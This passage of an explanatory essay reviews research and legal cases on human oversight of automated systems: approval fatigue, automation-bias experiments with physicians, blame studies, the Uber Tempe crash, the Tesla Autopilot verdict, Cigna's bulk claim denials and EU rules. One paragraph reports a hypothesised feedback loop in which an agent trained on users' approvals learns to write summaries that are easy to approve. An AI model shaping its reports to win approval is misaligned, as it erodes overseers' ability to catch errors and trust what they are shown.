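Most of these experiments were short, but an adjuster may check the same model's work for years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They are mainly concerned with AI agents, which ask for permission so often that users may stop reading what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

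Their evidence for approval fatigue is weaker than their confidence suggests. They cite a post by the AI company Anthropic, a working paper, an anonymous author's website and a 2013 study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles. They also quote software developers who describe the work as stultifying. They do not say how many harmful actions a tired user approves.

A more direct study, by Shipi Dhanorkar, Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, found that developers who work with coding agents used shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. This finding explains how errors could get through, but it doesn't show how many do.

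The evidence on skill loss comes mostly from people who use AI to do a task, rather than people who oversee the AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study that reported a risk that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. They also mention early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The observational study cannot rule out that other changes at the same hospitals explain its result, and brain measurements taken during essay writing are only indirect evidence about whether someone reviewing an insurance file would miss an error.

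The rest is argument, though a plausible one. It builds on the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the operator has to step in only when something difficult has gone wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's careless approval counts as a success, and the agent may learn to produce summaries that are easy to approve. They present this as a risk and give no example of it happening.

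They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to use search engines with some scepticism. They answer that a search engine gives the user a page to judge, while an agent wants permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Only repeated measurement could settle that. The insurer could plant errors among its adjusters' files in the first month and again a year later. If the adjusters caught 50% of the errors the first time and only 35% of equally difficult ones the second, that would be good reason to think they were losing attention or skill.

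Mitchell and colleagues recommend this use of planted errors, along with regular practice without AI, rest breaks and rotation between tasks. They would also watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which a manager could use to judge staff rather than help them. Adjusters who knew that might leave each file open for longer.

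### Designs that helped

Some changes to the overseer's screen have improved results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how reliable each recommendation was, based on ratings from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

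This is encouraging because it required little extra work from the physicians. But they received both aids together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is also as much another automatic check as an aid to human judgement, and like any check that compares models, it misses errors the models share.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, but Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that one format of explanation helped. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, they gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis on its own, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate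 than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their own figures leave room for doubt. GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases when it explained itself step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list, so some radiologists simply had better advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and bare advice 30.6% of the time, which is no difference at all. In an analysis limited to cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. (Spitzer and colleagues point out that this also removes the cases where AI could make the most difference.)

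The list of five diagnoses was clearly a bad format for catching errors. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Perhaps showing several options makes the top one seem well considered, even though it can also seem like a way to encourage thought.

Another approach is to make the overseer record a view before seeing the AI's answer, as in the insurer's rewritten ethics statement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions that force people to think reduced overreliance. Users may like such systems less. Recording a view first also does not fully prevent overreliance. The physicians who worked with CORA all wrote down their own answers first but still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

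Dividing the task might work better. In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person's was final. Only three experiments assigned separate parts to each in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be chance. At the insurer, the model could extract the dates and costs from a file, and the adjuster could decide whether the policy covers the damage. The adjuster would then bring their own knowledge to the decision, though somebody would still have to check the dates.

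### How responsible overseers feel

A more drastic way to prevent errors is to remove the wrong options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that got into ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action. Some participants could choose from all six actions, while for others an AI greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

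People with a single option made better and faster decisions than the others. They also felt less responsible for the crash, said they knew less about why it happened, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Two options were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, and people with six felt no more responsible than people with two. Everyone could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, presumably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

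People in all four groups held the system's developer about equally responsible, so the responsibility that these overseers no longer felt did not pass to the developer. It is unclear whether blame for the AI changed. According to the abstract, judgements about the AI did not differ between the groups, but the results section reports a statistically significant difference between people with one option and people with six. It does not specify in words which group blamed the AI more.

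An insurer could produce the same situation by giving its adjusters a screen with one working button. If adjusters reacted like the participants, they would feel less responsible for a wrong refusal, and nobody would hold the software's developer more responsible to compensate. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the deployer's responsibility, though, and the insurer would be an obvious party to blame because it chose the screen. They also warn against adding a pointless second option to make the overseer feel responsible without giving them more control.

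### Whom other people blame

The drone's overseers judged themselves, but Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied the judgements of outsiders in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about cases in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine had killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but if both had, they blamed the person more than the machine. This partly fits the moral crumple zone, because a human error drew attention away from the machine's faults, though participants did not excuse the machine altogether.

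In the storm claim, too, both the model and the adjuster made a mistake. If people judged insurance as they judged cars, they would blame the adjuster more than the model. But an insurance claim is slower and less deadly than a car crash, and the company behind the decision is easier to see.

In a 2025 experiment, mock jurors read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the information about AI changed. The table shows the share of jurors who sided with the patient, using figures from 2 Minute Medicine (2025).

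| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it misses such problems | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when an AI had found the bleed. An AI that had missed it did not protect the radiologist significantly more than having no AI, unless the jurors also knew its error rate, meaning the share of scans the AI calls clear that are not clear. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein, one of the researchers, as saying that the percentages made jurors "more radiologist friendly".

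Disclosing error rates could therefore protect the insurer's adjusters, though its lawyers might prefer to keep the rates private. A jury that knew the model was wrong on 5% of claims might be more forgiving of an adjuster who had trusted it. It might also be less forgiving of the insurer, but the experiment didn't test this, because the mock jurors judged only the radiologist.

The way people assign blame gives overseers a reason to agree with the AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who either accepted or rejected an AI's advice and then harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that the American evidence suggests jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable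 for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. An adjuster who feared blame might therefore approve every recommendation. In the invented case, the insurer would then make 500 wrong decisions a month again, while still paying the adjusters' salaries.

The way a radiologist works can also change the verdict. Penn State describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, again about a missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the experiment is evidence that a second reading could help a hospital in court, but not that it catches more bleeds.

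### What a vignette leaves out

Participants in these studies judged short descriptions or a simulated drone, and nobody's job or money was at stake. Real jurors hear witnesses, argue with one another and learn far more detail, as 2 Minute Medicine notes. They may hear that a hospital gave its radiologists too little time, or that a vendor knew about a fault. If a description includes only one person to blame, the results cannot show whether a jury would shift responsibility to the hospital or the vendor.

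The descriptions also make clear what the AI found and what the person did. After a real accident, establishing this can take months, and as Elish observed, the public may already have blamed someone by then. Many cases never reach a jury because the parties settle or the injured person never learns that a system was involved. The section "Accidents, court cases and legal duties" covers real verdicts.

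Experiments are better at showing which facts change people's judgement than at predicting verdicts, because the groups read the same story apart from one detail. Mock jurors who read that the AI had found the brain bleed differed by 23 points from those who read that it had missed it, and this difference is more informative than either percentage alone. A radiologist's lawyer would be wrong to take 72.9% as the chance of losing such a case, but would have good reason to worry if the AI had been right.

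## Accidents, court cases and legal duties

In real accidents and lawsuits, what the overseer could see and do helps to determine who pays and who gets a criminal record.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The overseer, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

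The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to then delay emergency braking for a second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard after that if it was too late to avoid a crash. Uber relied on the operator to act instead.

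Vasquez could probably have prevented the death. The streetlights were bright enough, nothing blocked the view, and the car could stop in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. But Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. (Her lawyers disputed this. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), they said she was looking at staff messages on a work phone while the show played on another phone.)

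In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Vasquez had causal power, and the information she needed was in front of her. Her self-control is harder to judge. The NTSB writes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Still, streaming a show is a choice, unlike letting one's mind wander, so the dullness of the job reduces her blame but does not remove it.

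Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. During tests it switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company's training covered pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, but its software could not anticipate them. This fits a pattern that Kroll and colleagues find in disasters such as Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle explosion, where organisations knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act on them.

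The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign fault, so this ranking is not a verdict, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the attorney for that county, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous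 Vehicles Levels*.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only". Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the accident (Meyer, 2019), but only Vasquez, the overseer, faced criminal punishment. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that Vasquez had more control than the operators Elish describes.

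### A Florida jury and Tesla's Autopilot

In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned part of the blame for a fatal crash to Tesla, the developer of the driver-assistance system Autopilot. George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo in April 2019 when he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

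McGee could have looked up and braked, and he admitted that he was not driving safely. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom did not think his conduct automatically proved this, since McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought that drivers might have trouble finding information about the system's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). An overseer's knowledge depends partly on what the developer tells them, and a jury could decide whether Tesla had told McGee enough.

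The jury also considered whether Autopilot's design was defective. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that drivers could switch it on where Tesla had not designed it to work, such as the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The law firm WSHB, which writes from the defence side, says the other alleged defect was that the car did not monitor the driver's attention adequately. Both criticisms concern how Tesla prepared for distracted drivers.

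The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the total harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Of this, $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. McGee was not a defendant in this trial because the victims had settled a separate lawsuit against him (Fortune, 2025).

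In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, and the company appealed to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports the appeal, lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw the verdict out. If the court doesn't, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

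The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limits on punitive damages, argues that Tesla should pay none because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla had taken steps to reduce misuse, and the jury held the driver, McGee, mainly responsible. The last reason would let the overseer's fault protect the company. That is unconvincing if the defect was a failure to plan for inattentive drivers, because the missing safeguard should have dealt with inattention like McGee's.

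The other two reasons are stronger. Florida allows punitive damages only when there is clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. According to the foundation, Tesla had studied how drivers used Autopilot and improved its warnings, which suggests some concern for safety even if the design was defective. The appeals court could accept this argument and cancel the $200 million in punitive damages but leave Tesla responsible for 33% of the harm.

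Other cases have gone differently. In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla in a case where the company argued that the driver had been drinking and that nothing proved Autopilot was on (Fortune, 2023). In 2022 California prosecutors charged another Tesla driver, whose car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people, with vehicular manslaughter. The Florida verdict therefore shows that a developer can be held responsible even when the overseer was plainly careless, but it does not show that this usually happens.

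### Doctors who signed denials in bulk

Unlike a driver, who has only seconds to react, an insurer can choose how long a review takes. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. If they were not, it sent the claim to a company doctor, who could sign a batch of denials without opening the patients' files.

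ProPublica obtained internal records from 2022 in which Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At five minutes per claim, the pace of the hurried adjusters in the invented case, the work would have taken 25,000 hours. The doctors could have reviewed few of the claims carefully, since spending five minutes on just one in 250 would have used up all their time.

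These doctors had the training to judge a claim and the authority to approve it, but no time to learn anything about the patient, so they could not have noticed when an unusual case justified the treatment. Patients whose claims Cigna wrongly denied had to appeal or pay the bill themselves.

Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine procedures, that the software only matched codes and was not AI, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. These points answer some of the criticism, but a patient can still face a large bill after treatment, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim is no better a check on simple software than on AI.

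Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. One question is whether signing a batch of denials counts as the medical director's review that the patients' health plans promised. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, without deciding whether Cigna owed the patients money.

UnitedHealth faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. The company says the program is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to go ahead. In both lawsuits the patients blame the insurer rather than the doctors who signed the denials. One reason may be that their contracts are with the insurer, which also has the money to pay damages.

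### What these cases leave out

The complaint against UnitedHealth shows how selected cases can mislead. It alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90%, because patients won more than 90% of their appeals. But it also estimates that only 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the true error rate could be very low or very high. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, though some may not appeal because they are ill or do not know they can.

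Harms that an overseer prevents leave even less of a record. If a test driver brakes in time for a pedestrian, the company may log it, but there is no federal investigation. When an adjuster catches 250 wrong recommendations a month, the people helped never learn that anything was wrong, while a single missed error can end up in court. A collection of accidents and lawsuits would therefore make human oversight look useless even if it worked most of the time.

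Court verdicts also leave out cases that settle. Fortune notes that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or a settlement, so the few that reach a jury are unusual. Hindsight also affects the accident reports. Kroll and colleagues are right that organisations often knew of a hazard before a disaster, but organisations also know of many hazards that never lead to one, and nobody investigates those in as much detail.

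Accidents and lawsuits provide information that companies rarely publish. Without an investigation, outsiders would probably not know that Uber's supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Such details are good evidence of how oversight can fail, and they suggest what to check elsewhere. To estimate how often it fails, researchers would need records of successful interventions and near misses as well as accidents.

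### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, organisations must arrange oversight before any harm occurs. Article 14 sets out what the provider (roughly, the developer) must build, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do. Both apply only to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems. In 2026 the EU adopted amendments postponing them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

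The table includes related duties on record-keeping from other parts of the Act.

| Subject | The provider must | The deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Automation bias | Enable overseers to remain aware of it | Give overseers the necessary support |
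| Power | Enable overseers to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system | Give overseers the authority to do so |
| Faults in use | Explain in the instructions which oversight measures the system needs | Monitor the system, report serious risks and suspend its use |
| Records | Design the system to log events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally, whereas an ethics statement may appear to make "a trained adjuster" solely responsible. Under the Act, the organisations must give the overseer the means to do the job, and authorities can fine them if they don't.

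The Act is much less specific about whether the oversight works. It sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Cigna's doctors had competence, training and authority, so a European regulator who objected to 1.2 seconds per claim would have to argue that the doctors lacked "necessary support", or that their review was not effective oversight. Both arguments seem strong, but the regulator would need the timing data to make them.

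Many consequential systems also fall outside the high-risk category. For private insurance, the Act lists only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A model that recommends refusing storm claims is not listed, so the invented insurer would have neither of these duties even if it operated in the EU.

Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve every message, she would gain little from using it. They propose that she set rules and limits in advance, specify when the agent must ask her, and inspect its records afterwards. They argue that this arrangement is compatible with Article 14, though courts may not consider the question for years.

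### When a human exempts a decision

Some rules apply only when no person is involved, which gives organisations a reason to involve one. Shortly before the Uber crash, Arizona began requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the cars met certain safety conditions. Uber did not have to submit this confirmation because its car had an operator.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) creates the same incentive on a larger scale. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a law permits it, if the person explicitly consents, or if it is necessary for a contract with them. In the last two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The company must also provide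 meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

A company can avoid these duties if a person takes a real part in the decision. Wilson and colleagues suspect that most uses of AI escape the rules this way, and that the public may learn very little about what the people involved do. They overstate the effect when they write that the right of access applies only to solely automated decisions, since anyone can ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. The right to learn about the logic behind a decision does largely depend on Article 22.

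European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2018. Under their guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An adjuster who signs letters without reading them would not meet this standard, but the claimant sees only the signature and would struggle to prove that nobody had read the file.

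In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had supplied a low score for a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that, if so, the applicant could not get an explanation from either of them, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

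After this ruling, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by putting a person at the end of the process, and that person's influence on the result matters more. If the insurer bought its model from a vendor and its adjusters followed nearly every recommendation to refuse a claim, a court might treat the vendor's recommendation as the decision. It is less certain how the ruling applies when one company both produces the recommendation and acts on it, or how closely staff must follow a score to draw on it "strongly". A company could also tell its staff to overturn a few recommendations to look independent, which would not make its decisions more accurate.

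Article 22 can even favour the arrangement that produces more mistakes. The insurer made fewer mistakes when its adjusters studied only the riskiest claims than when they hurried through them all. But decisions on the claims they never opened are clearly solely automated, while even a hurried review arguably takes a decision outside Article 22. A sensible compromise would be to automate only approvals, which few claimants would contest, and have an adjuster study every refusal. This would work only if refusals were rare enough for the adjusters to have time to study each one.

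### Compensation

The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, will partly fill that gap. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

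The directive also limits how much a manufacturer can benefit from an overseer's mistake. If a defective program misses a brain bleed and a hurried radiologist misses it too, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover some of it from the hospital. In Florida, by contrast, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, so Tesla's share of the compensation was only 33%. The European patient would still have to establish a defect, and a program that misses an occasional bleed is not necessarily defective.

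This directive would not help the claimant with storm damage, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss such as an unpaid insurance claim. The claimant's best option is probably to sue the insurer under the policy. The court would then decide whether the policy covers the damage, and it would not matter whether the model or the adjuster misread the date.

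The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for negligence claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still depend on each country's rules.

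The proposal had its own exemption for human involvement, excluding harm from a decision that a person made after considering an AI system's advice. The reasoning was that a claimant can trace such harm to a human act without special help. Wilson and colleagues object that this gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop and say no more about it. They have a point. In the storm case, a claimant who traced the refusal to a human act would find the adjuster's signature, but would still need the insurer's records to learn about the quota and the missing weather data.

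### Whether the law should require oversight

One can support mandatory oversight without believing that people catch most errors. Gaube and colleagues describe it as one layer of protection among several, for the risks that remain after technical safeguards. A person may notice that someone has manipulated a system, or that a technically correct result is unfair.

A legal duty also protects safeguards that a company might otherwise drop to save money or time. Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, then restored the second after Herzberg's death. Liability might have discouraged the cut, but it takes effect only after someone has been harmed, and usually only if that person sues. Overseers can also cite a duty like the one in Article 26 when they ask for more time or better information.

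Green objects to such policies because lawmakers may require a person to be involved and neglect everything else. When Uber began testing self-driving cars in Arizona, the state's only rule on operating them was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, should direct it if necessary. Uber could comply with a single unsupervised operator. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision that denies care as medically unnecessary. They must consider the patient's own circumstances, but the law sets no minimum time for the decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

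Both sides could accept a law requiring evidence about the overseer's work. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona make companies submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, and that experts evaluate it before the state allowed any tests. Green wants public agencies to provide similar evidence before they use an algorithm. Such a requirement would delay products, and the experts may misjudge them. If a driving system is safer than an ordinary driver, delaying it could lead to more deaths. The Washington Legal Foundation makes a related argument that large punitive awards discourage companies from developing safety technology.

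An adequate plan need not have been expensive for Uber, because the car already had a camera that filmed the operators. After the crash, the company installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds.
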